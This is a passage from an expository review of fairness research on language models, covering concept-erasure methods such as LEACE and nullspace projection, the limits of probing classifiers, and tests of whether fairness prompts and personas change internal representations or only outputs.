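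Some of what survives debiasing may be differences in topic rather than bias. The most female words in the 2016 vectors include "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male include "rookie" and "training camp". A classifier can separate these by topic, and word vectors need to keep the difference between maternity and sport to be useful. In the neighbour test, a word like "chemist" may likewise count as male only because it is close to other scientific words that once leaned male. A figure of 92.5% therefore does not mean that 92.5% of the bias survived.

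Gonen and Goldberg answer that the clusters matter because a later program could use them. A CV classifier trained on biased past decisions could learn to favour men through stereotypically male words, without being given a candidate's gender. They did not build such a classifier, so their experiments show that the representations encode bias but not whether any program uses it.

Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but "does not determine it". Beyond word vectors too, a debiasing method can be relied on to remove only what its definition of bias measures. It may also remove other things, but only a separate test can show that.

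### A defeated adversary

The definition of bias can also be a classifier. In adversarial training, an encoder (a network that turns a text into a vector) learns some task while a second classifier, the adversary, learns to read a protected attribute from the same vector. The encoder $h$ and the task classifier $c$ are trained to minimise

$$L(c(h(x)), y) - L(\text{adv}(h(x)), z)$$

where $L$ measures error, $y$ is the right answer to the task and $z$ is the attribute. The encoder does well when the task classifier succeeds and the adversary fails. If the adversary can do no better than a coin toss, the attribute appears to be gone.

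In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested whether adversarial training removes demographic information from an encoder's representations. In one experiment, they trained an encoder to predict whether tweets were positive or negative, while an adversary was trained to predict race from the encoder's representations. The race labels were estimated from users' locations and wording. Half the tweets carried each label, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%. A new classifier with the same design, trained on the finished encoder's representations of the same tweets, reached 56.0%.

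The other combinations of task and attribute gave similar results. The "mention" task was to predict whether a tweet had addressed another user.

| Task | Attribute | Fresh classifier, ordinary training | Fresh classifier, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

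Adversarial training removed some of the information in every case, and 56% is not a strong signal about any one author. But the result isn't luck, because with 10,000 test tweets, chance alone would typically move it by only about half a percentage point. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the fresh classifier did better, at 59.7%.

This is probably because the encoder only has to beat one adversary in its current state at each training step, while a new classifier starts from different weights. Elazar and Goldberg found that new classifiers could recover the attributes from the training tweets too, so the encoder had not simply failed to generalise. Using five adversaries at once helped somewhat, lowering the figure for race and sentiment to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could not learn its main task at all.

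### Erasing every linear trace

Several of the same researchers then turned this failure into a procedure. If a fresh classifier can still find gender, delete whatever it found and train another. In iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*, each round trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If $u$ is its list of weights, scaled to length one, the procedure replaces every vector $x$ with

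$$x - (u \cdot x)\,u$$

That classifier now computes the same total for every word, so it can't distinguish between them. Each later round trains a new classifier on what is left, until linear classifiers do no better than guessing.

Gender in GloVe vectors was spread over many more directions than people would think to look for. A linear classifier could initially tell male-leaning from female-leaning words with 100% accuracy, and 35 rounds of removing learned directions reduced this to 49.3%. Removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she", left accuracy at 80.7%, while removing ten learned directions reduced it to 54.4%.

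Ravfogel and colleagues then repeated Gonen and Goldberg's tests. The clusters no longer matched gender, and none of the three association tests gave a significant result. But the neighbour correlation for professions only fell from 0.852 to 0.734, and a small neural network could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy. Oddly, the kind of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance, so a tester who relied on it alone would have concluded that gender was gone.

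Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) showed in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that the many rounds were unnecessary. A single projection, which deletes the direction from one group's average vector to the other's, protected the vectors about as well against linear classifiers.

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess about the group if and only if every group has the same average vector. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector, so groups with the same average vector also have the same average score. For any convex loss (roughly, a penalty that grows at a steady or increasing rate as a wrong score gets further off), giving everyone that average score produces a loss no higher than using their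 individual scores. The best linear classifier is therefore no better than one that ignores its input.

Their method, least-squares concept erasure or LEACE, makes the averages equal while moving the vectors as little as possible:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the vectors. $W$ rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the part that correlates with the group, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. With two groups, and provided the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the vectors has an inverse, this simplifies to

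$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the two group averages. Each vector slides along the line that joins the averages, and the two averages end up in the same place. The guarantee is exact for the data used to fit the eraser and approximate for new data.

Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to representations of short biographies from BERT, an early Google transformer model that processes text but does not generate it. A classifier then predicted each person's profession from these representations. They measured bias as the gap in the classifier's accuracy between women and men of the same profession, combined over all professions. Erasure cut this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while overall accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the classifier to the erased representations,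 the gap rose again to 0.158.

This gap may persist even though no linear classifier can detect gender, partly because LEACE equalises averages over everyone, whereas the gap compares people within a profession. Suppose a set of biographies contains equal numbers of women and men, and that 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. The rest are surgeons. Each biography's vector has two coordinates. The first is 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, and the second is +1 for women and −1 for men. LEACE sets the second coordinate to zero. It also equalises the averages of the first, which are 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men, by lowering that coordinate by 0.3 for every woman and raising it by 0.3 for every man.

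| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Surgeons | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The averages now match, as the theorem requires. But anyone who knows that a person is a nurse can now tell that person's gender from the first coordinate, which was not possible before the erasure.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that some version of this is unavoidable. If the attribute and the task are correlated, making the averages equal overall makes them unequal within at least one class of the task, unless the eraser also destroys the linear signal for the task. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty. In their experiment with biographies, they trained each round's gender classifier on people from a single profession.

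### Four points that no line separates

The restriction to linear classifiers matters even when nobody knows the profession. If one group is at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the other is at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both groups have the average (0, 0), so LEACE leaves all four points where they are. A nonlinear classifier can still tell the groups apart.

No linear classifier can separate the groups. Its score for a point $(x, y)$ is $ax + by + c$, and the scores of each group's two points add up to $2c$. To put the first group above zero and the second below it, $2c$ would have to be both positive and negative. Multiplying each point's coordinates still recovers the attribute fully, because the product is 1 for everyone in the first group and −1 for everyone in the second.

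A line that cuts off the corner at (1, 1) classifies three of the four points correctly, which is better than chance. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns convex losses rather than the number of correct answers. The score $x + y - 1$ is so far off on the fourth point that its average logistic loss is 0.997, compared with 0.693 for answering "50%" every time. Ordinary training would therefore choose the constant answer, and a tester would report that the probe had found nothing.

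*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) contains an example similar to the one in *LEACE*. Each group has two points, and a curved boundary still separates the groups after LEACE. He et al. found the same problem in real data when they used LEACE to erase attributes of celebrity photographs from the representations of four image models. They measured the chance that a classifier would rank a random photograph with the attribute above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing. A linear probe tested on the data used for the erasure scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem guarantees. On new photographs, linear classifiers scored between 0.538 and 0.554, and small neural networks between 0.863 and 0.903.

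Whether this matters for a language model depends on what information the model can use. Its feed-forward steps are nonlinear, so in principle they could compute something like the product of two coordinates. Belrose and colleagues argue that networks seem to store many features linearly, so linear erasure might be enough in practice. As evidence, they erased linear information about parts of speech at every layer of a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. Its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions had no visible effect. This shows that the model used the linear information, but not whether a model that had lost linear access to gender would use nonlinear information about it instead.

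Some newer methods also try to remove nonlinear information. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that, in some settings, classifiers could recover gender from GloVe vectors at only close to chance accuracy, though erasure gets stronger as the method keeps fewer dimensions. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) measure how much useful information is lost as the attribute is erased. They find that less is lost in more capable models, whose representations separate the attribute more clearly from the useful information. These methods have weaker guarantees than LEACE. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), earlier nonlinear methods offer only limited guarantees of complete erasure. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no general guarantee is feasible without detailed knowledge of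 how the data were generated, since in the worst case a representation could hold the attribute in encrypted form.

### When benchmarks improve and encoded gender does not

All of these methods target representations directly, but many others target a model's output. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, a TrustNLP workshop paper, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) tested how those methods affect internal representations. They applied several debiasing methods to BERT and to RoBERTa, a similar model, scored the models' word predictions on bias benchmarks, and then measured how easily a probe could extract a person's gender from the hidden states for a biography. They report this as compression, where a higher number means gender is easier to extract.

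One method, dropout, randomly switches off parts of the network during additional training. It improved the smaller BERT on all three benchmarks, though only slightly on one. But compression in the final layer rose from 23.47 to 24.63. That increase is only 5%, so dropout probably left encoded gender roughly unchanged.

The comparison is more telling for the larger BERT, on which Zakizadeh and Pilehvar tested a method that replaces gendered words in the training text with neutral ones. They used it once to train the model from the start and once as additional training for a finished model. The ideal score is 100 on both StereoSet's combined measure and DiFair, a benchmark of gender neutrality.

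| Version of the larger BERT | StereoSet | DiFair | Encoded gender, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.99 | 58.70 | 23.08 |
| Neutral text from the start | 70.59 | 84.26 | 11.98 |
| Neutral text added afterwards | 69.14 | 84.56 | 20.34 |

The two repaired versions score almost the same on these two benchmarks, but by this measure one has lost about half of its encoded gender and the other about an eighth. They did differ on a third benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, where the bias score improved slightly for the first version and worsened slightly for the second.

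These numbers measure whether the models encode gender, which pronouns in the biographies usually reveal, and not whether they stereotype. Interpreting a probe's success is a separate problem. The models are small and old, and none of the debiasing methods used prompting. When Zakizadeh and Pilehvar trained the models further to predict people's professions, without debiasing them, encoded gender fell sharply, in many cases below the level in a network that had started from random weights. They suspect that much of the bias in such systems comes from the classifier added on top, where a probe of the hidden states would miss it.

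## What probes can and cannot show

Much of the argument that steering conceals bias relies on probes, small classifiers that predict an attribute from a model's hidden states. A probe can score well even when the model has no stereotype, or no better than chance when it has one.

### How researchers train and test a probe

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, trained probes on six open models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-7B. For gender they wrote 340 pairs of sentences that differ only in a gendered word, such as "The man works as a carpenter" and "The woman works as a carpenter". They ran each sentence through a model, saved the hidden states at a middle layer and averaged them over the tokens, so that each sentence became one list of numbers, $h$. The probe turns this list into a probability that the sentence is about a man:

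$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training the probe sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $p$ is high for sentences about men and low for sentences about women. It does not change the language model.

The probe then classifies sentences that were not in its training set. Hai and Li kept both sentences of each pair in the same set, so the probe was never tested on a carpenter sentence after training on its counterpart. They scored the probe by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it gives a random sentence about a man a higher $p$ than a random sentence about a woman. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

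Whether a probe's score is good depends on the baseline. The obvious baseline is chance, which isn't always 50%. If 86% of the words in a text are not part of any name, a probe for names can score 86% by labeling every word "not a name".

A classifier given only the input text is a harder baseline. *Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models* uses 903 invented prompts about high-stakes decisions. Some mention a person's demographics as an administrative detail, and others present them as subtly relevant to the decision. Probes distinguished the two kinds with an AUC of 0.93, but a classifier that only counted their words reached 0.82. Word choice could therefore account for about three-quarters of the probes' improvement over guessing.

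The right way to test whether one particular direction in the hidden states carries gender is to compare it with random directions, as Bouchouchi and colleagues did for their fine-tuned models.

### Random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech, out of 45 possible tags, from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. Such a probe might succeed because the states distinguish nouns from verbs, or because it can recognise each word and has memorised its usual tag.

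To separate these explanations, they built a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence, and trained the same kind of probe on these meaningless tags. The probe can learn them only by memorising. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

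| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on real tags. But the large network does almost as well on nonsense tags, so its 97.3% on real tags gives little information about ELMo.

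Selectivity also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language. The word "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so pure memorising is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights instead of a trained one. If that accuracy came only from the probe, the swap should have made no difference. Selectivity therefore depends partly on how easily a probe can identify words from the states.

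Researchers still use such controls and adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the suspected shortcut was a state's position in the text, so the control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. On average, the real probes' AUC was 0.284 higher than the controls' on a Llama model and 0.263 higher on a Qwen model.

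A probe trained to detect stereotypes may only be recognising professions. Hai and Li took 160 sentences with no gendered words, such as "The person works as a carpenter", and labelled each one by whether men or women dominate the job. A linear probe trained on these labels reached an AUC of 1.000 in every model. However, the sentences covered only 16 professions, each in several sentence frames, and the same profession could appear in both training and test sentences. Because each sentence was represented by at least 768 numbers, a linear probe could probably have learned any labelling of the 16 professions, including a random one.

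Their other test avoids this. They took the probe trained on the sentences about men and women, in which every profession appeared with both genders, and applied it unchanged to the neutral sentences. It ranked male-dominated jobs above female-dominated ones with an AUC between 0.688 and 0.873, depending on the model. This is encoded bias, because nothing in the neutral sentences indicates the worker's gender. The evidence is weaker than 160 independent sentences would provide, though. If each profession counts as one observation, an AUC of 0.688 is only about 1.3 standard errors above chance, and 0.873 is about 2.5.

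### Reading the name, or the answer

On the original pairs, the probes scored 1.000 for gender, race, religion and age in all six models. These scores show that the models encode the attributes, but they don't measure bias, because the two sentences in each pair differ in a word that gives the group away, such as "man" or "woman" for gender and "Christian" or "Muslim" for religion. A probe can likewise detect an attribute from the name on a CV, whether or not the prompt also contains an anti-bias instruction.

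A probe can also detect the model's answer. Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, studied chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to reason step by step before it answers. They asked five open models questions about gender for which the correct answer was always "unknown." The prompting raised Mistral-7B's rate of correct answers on BBQ from 64% to 95%, but lowered that of QwQ, a model trained to reason, from 85% to 68% on a benchmark about money and gender.

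Pearman and colleagues then measured whether each attention head in QwQ and two other Qwen models attended more to the stereotyped option or to its opposite. In each model, they picked two layers with strongly biased attention, one with little biased attention and one at random. At each layer they trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict whether the model had chosen the stereotyped answer, the opposite one or "unknown". On StereoSet, the probe at Qwen-7B's layer with little biased attention matched the model's choice on every test question when the model answered without step-by-step reasoning, and on 84.6% when it reasoned step by step. They conclude that gender bias is present throughout the hidden states and that chain-of-thought prompting has only a shallow effect on it.

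The probes cannot show whether steering removes bias or only conceals it. Their labels were the model's own answers, so when the model chose "unknown", an accurate probe also predicted "unknown". High agreement therefore shows that the hidden states match the output. A stereotype that a probe could read while the model answered "unknown" would be evidence of concealment, but this design cannot detect one. The probes also read the hidden state at the answer token, after the model had made its choice. Pearman and colleagues acknowledge that data leakage may have inflated the scores.

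The finding about attention is also less surprising than it sounds. In Qwen-7B, the low-attention layer (20) came after both high-attention layers (8 and 16). The residual stream carries information forwards, so layer 20 should contain what the earlier layers added. In Qwen-32B, the low-attention layer (10) came before both high-attention layers. The probe there matched only 62.5% of the model's StereoSet answers without reasoning, while always predicting "unknown" would have matched 75%. With reasoning, the probe matched 80%, compared with 67.5% for always predicting "unknown", but each of these test sets had only about 40 questions.

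### Present but unused

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present in a model. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted the information and observed how the model's behaviour changed. They used iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier and removes the direction it finds. They applied this to BERT's final hidden states, then had BERT predict words from what was left.

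Any deletion does some damage, so they also deleted the same number of random directions. If this lowers accuracy as much as deleting the property does, the drop is not evidence that the model used the property. They then restored the deleted labels and retrained the output step. For part of speech, this brought accuracy back to 97.3%, which suggests that the damage came from losing that property.

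Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, because the words were visible in its input.

| Property | Commonest label | Probe accuracy | Words predicted after deletion | Words predicted after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 31.8% | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 86.1% | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
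| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find phrase boundaries far more often than chance, yet deleting that information slightly improved BERT's word predictions. Across these four properties and two others, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from deletion, although six properties are too few to rule out a correlation. To delete one of the other two, a word's grammatical role, the method had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Removing 738 random dimensions did nearly as much damage, so that result is weak evidence about whether BERT uses grammatical role to predict words.

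A null result also depends on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words and BERT had to predict them from context, deleting information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.3%. Information that BERT didn't need for visible words therefore helped somewhat with hidden ones. The deletion is also linear and affects only the final layer, so BERT could have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggest.

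### A faithful map that the model may not consult

Robbani distinguishes a further property, fidelity, which is how closely a model's internal arrangement of groups matches the way those groups differ in reality. His 169 groups each combine two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. For every pair of groups of the same type, he measured how far apart their answers were in Pew Research Center surveys and how far apart their representations were inside Mistral-7B. Fidelity is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances.

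To test whether Mistral uses the information, he copied activations from a prompt about one group into a run about another, a technique called activation patching. He patched all 32 attention heads of layer 11 at the token that identifies the group. If Mistral uses the information at that point, its predicted answers should move towards the real answers of the group he copied from.

| Groups defined by | Fidelity | Patching at layer 11, p-value |
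|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.63 | 0.022 |
| Education and income | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Religion and party | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Race and party | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Race and ideology | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| Race and religion | 0.21 | 0.27 |

Only the race and ideology pair remains statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and its map is one of the least faithful. Patching for this pair recovered 42% of the effect of swapping the whole identity in the prompt.

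Robbani's result on readability shows how a probe can mislead. A probe on a single attention head came 21–31% closer to the real survey answers than Mistral's own answers did. But a baseline that ignored the group and averaged other groups' real answers to the same question came closer still. Within each question, the probe's ranking of the groups had a correlation between −0.05 and 0.07 with the true ranking. The probe had mostly recovered how people in general answer a question.

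The patching experiment covers one model and only 12 pairs of groups per type. Its null results are weak evidence because changing one layer leaves any copies of the information in other layers intact. A small causal effect would also be hard to detect, since even a full swap of identity hardly moved Mistral's answers. The experiment shows that a model doesn't necessarily use a faithful map, but it can't show that the faithful maps go unused.

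### When a probe finds nothing

A probe's chance accuracy does not prove that a model cannot be using the information, although Elazar and colleagues treat it as proof. The four points from the discussion of LEACE, which no line separates, are one counterexample, and Hai and Li work out several others.

If we picture the hidden states for two groups as two clouds of points, the separation $s$ is the distance between their centres, measured in units of their spread. If every text contains a cue to the group, the best AUC a probe can reach is $\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 0.76 for a separation of 1, 0.92 for 2 and 0.998 for 4. The models in the study had separations between 8 and 40, so they all had an AUC of 1.000, which could not be used to rank them. Sentence templates also inflate the separation. On more natural paraphrases, Qwen's separation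 for gender fell from 8.3 to 2.8.

Most ordinary text gives no cue at all. Let $\alpha$ be the share of texts that do, and pick one text at random from each group. Both contain a cue with probability $\alpha^2$, exactly one does with probability $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$, and otherwise the probe has to guess. The best possible AUC is therefore

$$\text{AUC}_{\max} = \alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt{2}}\right) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

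When the separation is large, both values of $\Phi$ are close to 1 and the formula reduces to $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha(2-\alpha)$. If 30% of texts have a cue, the limit is 0.755, however sharply the model distinguishes the groups. With 300 texts, the real probes scored lower, between 0.67 and 0.73, because they had to learn their weights from limited data.

Hai and Li give the example of an auditor who tests a hundred sentences, few of which mention gender, and gets an AUC of 0.55. Suppose that five of them have a cue and that the model separates men from women perfectly. The best possible AUC is then

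$$0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.05 \times 1.95 \approx 0.549$$

A probe that only guesses will not score exactly 0.5 on every sample. With $n$ test texts, half from each group, its AUC varies with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{n+1}{3n^2}} \approx 0.058 \quad \text{for } n = 100$$

To be significant at the 5% level, the auditor's result has to exceed $0.5 + 1.645 \times 0.058 \approx 0.595$. Even the best possible probe would fall short about four times in five, and the auditor would find no trace of gender in a model that encodes it perfectly. An 80% chance of detecting it requires

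$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2}{3 \times 0.04875^2} \approx 870$$

test texts. If 30% of the texts had a cue, about 30 would be enough. These figures assume a single set of held-out texts. For cross-validation, in which every text takes a turn in the test set, Hai and Li recommend a standard deviation 40% larger, which roughly doubles the number.

Curvature can hide a difference too. A linear probe measures straight-line distance, but hidden states may lie on a curved surface, as cities do on a globe. On a sphere of curvature $\kappa$, two groups a distance $r$ apart along the surface are only

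$$c = \frac{2}{\sqrt{\kappa}} \sin\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}\,r}{2}\right)$$

apart in a straight line. This can never exceed the diameter, $2/\sqrt{\kappa}$. If $\kappa = 4$, groups at opposite poles are 1.57 apart along the surface but only 1 apart through the middle.

In simulations with noise in every direction, none of the nonlinear probes recovered the difference, and neither did a method that knew the exact sphere. On the real models, with 300 texts, small neural networks typically scored 0.015 lower than linear probes, and another nonlinear method 0.068 lower. Flexible probes need more data, so switching to one is a poor solution for a small audit. How much curvature matters in real models is uncertain, because Hai and Li's method of estimating curvature is off by 20–30% even on surfaces whose curvature is known.

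The formula for $\alpha$ assumes that a text without a cue gives no information about the group. The carpenter sentences show that this isn't quite true, because the job itself can carry a stereotype. An audit of natural text may therefore pick up a stereotyped association that its count of gendered words misses.

Comparing a model with and without an anti-bias instruction also helps interpret a null result. If the probe finds no stereotype even without the instruction, the test may have been too weak to detect one.

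### Reading a probe result

| Probe result | What follows | What does not follow | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High accuracy on texts with names or pronouns | The hidden states encode the attribute | The model stereotypes | Use texts with no cue to the group, and compare with a classifier that sees only the text |
| Equally high accuracy on random labels | The probe can memorise the task | The states encode a stereotype | Use a simpler probe and test it on professions it has not seen |
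| A probe trained on men and women ranks neutral job sentences by stereotype | The states encode a bias | The bias affects decisions | Alter the gender direction and compare the change in output with that from random directions |
| High agreement with the model's own answers | The states reflect the answer | A hidden bias lies behind a fair answer | Look for the stereotype before the model answers, in cases where it goes on to answer fairly |
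| The attribute is still readable under an anti-bias instruction | The instruction did not erase the attribute | The instruction conceals a bias | Alter the attribute inside the model, with and without the instruction |
| Chance accuracy on a small sample or one with few cues | Very little | The model is unbiased | Work out the sample needed, then repeat with more texts or more cues |
| Chance accuracy on a large enough sample | That layer has no linear signal of the size tested for | The information is absent from other layers or in nonlinear form | Probe other layers, and try nonlinear probes with more data |
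| Deleting readable information leaves the output unchanged | The model did not need that linear information at that layer for that task | It never uses the information | Repeat at earlier layers and on the decision of interest |

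## How far instructions and personas reach

An instruction that makes a model's answers fairer might change hidden states throughout the model, or it might act only just before the output. Cassese, Puccetti and Esuli (2025) tested this in *Prompt-based Bias Control in Large Language Models* by comparing the layers of three open models with and without a fairness instruction.

### Reading the layers

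They used the logit lens. It takes the step that normally turns a model's final hidden state into word scores and applies it to the state $h_\ell$ at an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\, W_U$$

LayerNorm rescales the state, and the matrix $W_U$ turns it into one score per token. These scores are what the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing.

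The sentences came from StereoSet, which supplies an unrelated word for each blank as well as a stereotyped and an opposed one. The base prompt asked for the most adequate word. The fair prompt also told the model to choose a word that was inoffensive and free from stereotypes. At each layer, Cassese and colleagues compared the three words' probabilities, so a layer with no preference would give each word about 33%. These are the shares for sentences about race:

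| Model | Layer | Stereotyped word, base prompt | Stereotyped word, fair prompt | Opposed word, base prompt | Opposed word, fair prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Second-to-last | 59.0% | 51.8% | 29.0% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Last | 63.2% | 52.7% | 26.0% | 36.8% |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | Second-to-last | 58.5% | 52.3% | 27.8% | 34.6% |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | Last | 59.8% | 53.5% | 27.7% | 35.9% |
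| Gemma 2 (9B) | Second-to-last | 82.5% | 81.7% | 9.2% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | Last | 62.5% | 51.4% | 32.7% | 42.2% |

In roughly the first half of each model, all three words stay near 33% under both prompts. Either the preference has not formed by then or the lens can't detect it.

In Llama and OLMo, the instruction's effect appears before the last layer. In Gemma, it is barely visible in the second-to-last layer but reaches 11 points in the last, as one would expect if the instruction only concealed a preference just before the output. But Gemma's last layer also cuts the stereotyped word's share by 20 points under the base prompt, even without the instruction. The fair prompt also lowers the share between layers 23 and 29, though the difference then fades before returning in the last layer. The last layer works only from the previous layer's hidden states, so either those states already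 carried the instruction's effect in a form the lens could not detect, or the last layer picked it up by attending to the instruction's tokens.

Cassese and colleagues apply the wrong standard when they conclude that fairness prompts do not fundamentally alter the preference for stereotypes, on the grounds that the stereotyped word stays ahead of the opposed one. A model without the bias would give the two words equal probability, so the prompts should be judged by how close they bring the words to an even split. If we leave out the unrelated word, the prompts lower the stereotyped word's share in Llama's last layer from 71% to 59%, which cuts its lead over an even split by more than half. The lead shrinks by slightly under half in OLMo and by about two-thirds in Gemma.

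These measurements are rough. The lens scored only the first token of each word, and none of the three words was ever among the model's most likely choices, so a preference between them may have little effect on what the model writes. Each prompt also began with three worked examples. In the set printed in the paper, the sample answers for "Afghanistan is a BLANK country" are "dangerous", "important" and "frame", so the prompt presented a stereotype as an acceptable answer before the instruction to avoid stereotypes.

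The figures may not be average probabilities, although the paper describes them that way. Every single-layer figure is a whole multiple of 1/960, as it would be if each were the share of 960 sentences in which a word scored highest of the three. If so, Gemma's second-to-last layer ranked the stereotyped word first in 792 sentences under the base prompt and 784 under the fair one. The word's probability could have fallen considerably while it still ranked first.

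In a separate test, people judged the models' answers. Under each prompt, each model gave eight words to fill the blank in each of 100 sentences about race. Cassese and colleagues deleted any word that appeared in both lists, then had three raters vote on whether each list contained stereotypes, without telling them which prompt had produced it. The share of stereotyped lists fell from 36% to 14% for Gemma and from 33% to 24% for Llama, but stayed at 31% for OLMo. The lens had shown a shift in all three models, so it did not predict which models' answers would improve.

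### Personas change the tone

A persona is a less direct way to steer a model. Companies already give their chatbots personalities, so if a kinder personality also made a model fairer, the added fairness would take no extra work. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (Feng, Fang and Evans, 2026) tested this on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each persona told the model to act as someone high or low in one of six traits, such as honesty or agreeableness, without mentioning prejudice. The agreeable persona, for example, forgives wrongs and judges others leniently.

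The models continued Wikipedia-style sentences about gender, race, religion and political ideology, and a program scored each continuation from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). If $\mu_i$ is the average score for group $i$ and there are $K$ groups, the between-group gap is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

The gap is the average difference in score over all pairs of groups. If continuations average 0.1 for one group and 0.3 for another, a persona that adds 0.4 to both makes the continuations much warmer but leaves the gap at 0.2.

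The personas often shifted the tone for all groups together, but rarely changed the gaps between them by more than sampling error could explain. The 12 personas, three models and four subjects gave 144 comparisons, of which about seven would appear significant by chance. The changes that stood out went in both directions. GPT-4o-mini's gap between races fell from 0.15 to 0.04 with the agreeable persona, while its gap between religions rose from 0.08 to 0.18 with a highly emotional one.

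This does not show that the other gaps stayed the same. The gender comparison used only 50 continuations per group. GPT-4o-mini's gender gap was 0.17 without a persona (95% interval 0.04 to 0.30) and 0.05 with the honest persona. That improvement would be large if real, but the sample is too small to confirm it. The results also depend on the scorer. When Feng and colleagues had another language model rate a subset of the continuations, its ratings matched the program's on the direction of 76% of the shifts in tone but only 54% of the changes in gaps.

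No persona reliably reduced bias on multiple-choice questions either, and some increased it. These were BBQ questions where the right answer was always "unknown", but Llama with the dishonest persona chose the stereotyped person on every question about physical appearance or social class.

Feng and colleagues treat a third test, word association, as their deepest. The model receives a list of good and bad words and assigns each to one of two groups, one marginalised ($a$) and one mainstream ($b$). If $N(a, \text{bad})$ is the number of bad words assigned to the marginalised group, and so on, the score is

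$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(a,\text{bad})}{N(a,\text{bad}) + N(a,\text{good})} + \frac{N(b,\text{good})}{N(b,\text{bad}) + N(b,\text{good})} - 1$$

A model scores 1 if it assigns every bad word to the marginalised group and every good word to the mainstream group, and about 0 if it assigns words at random. Without a persona, the three models averaged between 0.93 and 1.00, and most personas did not change their scores.

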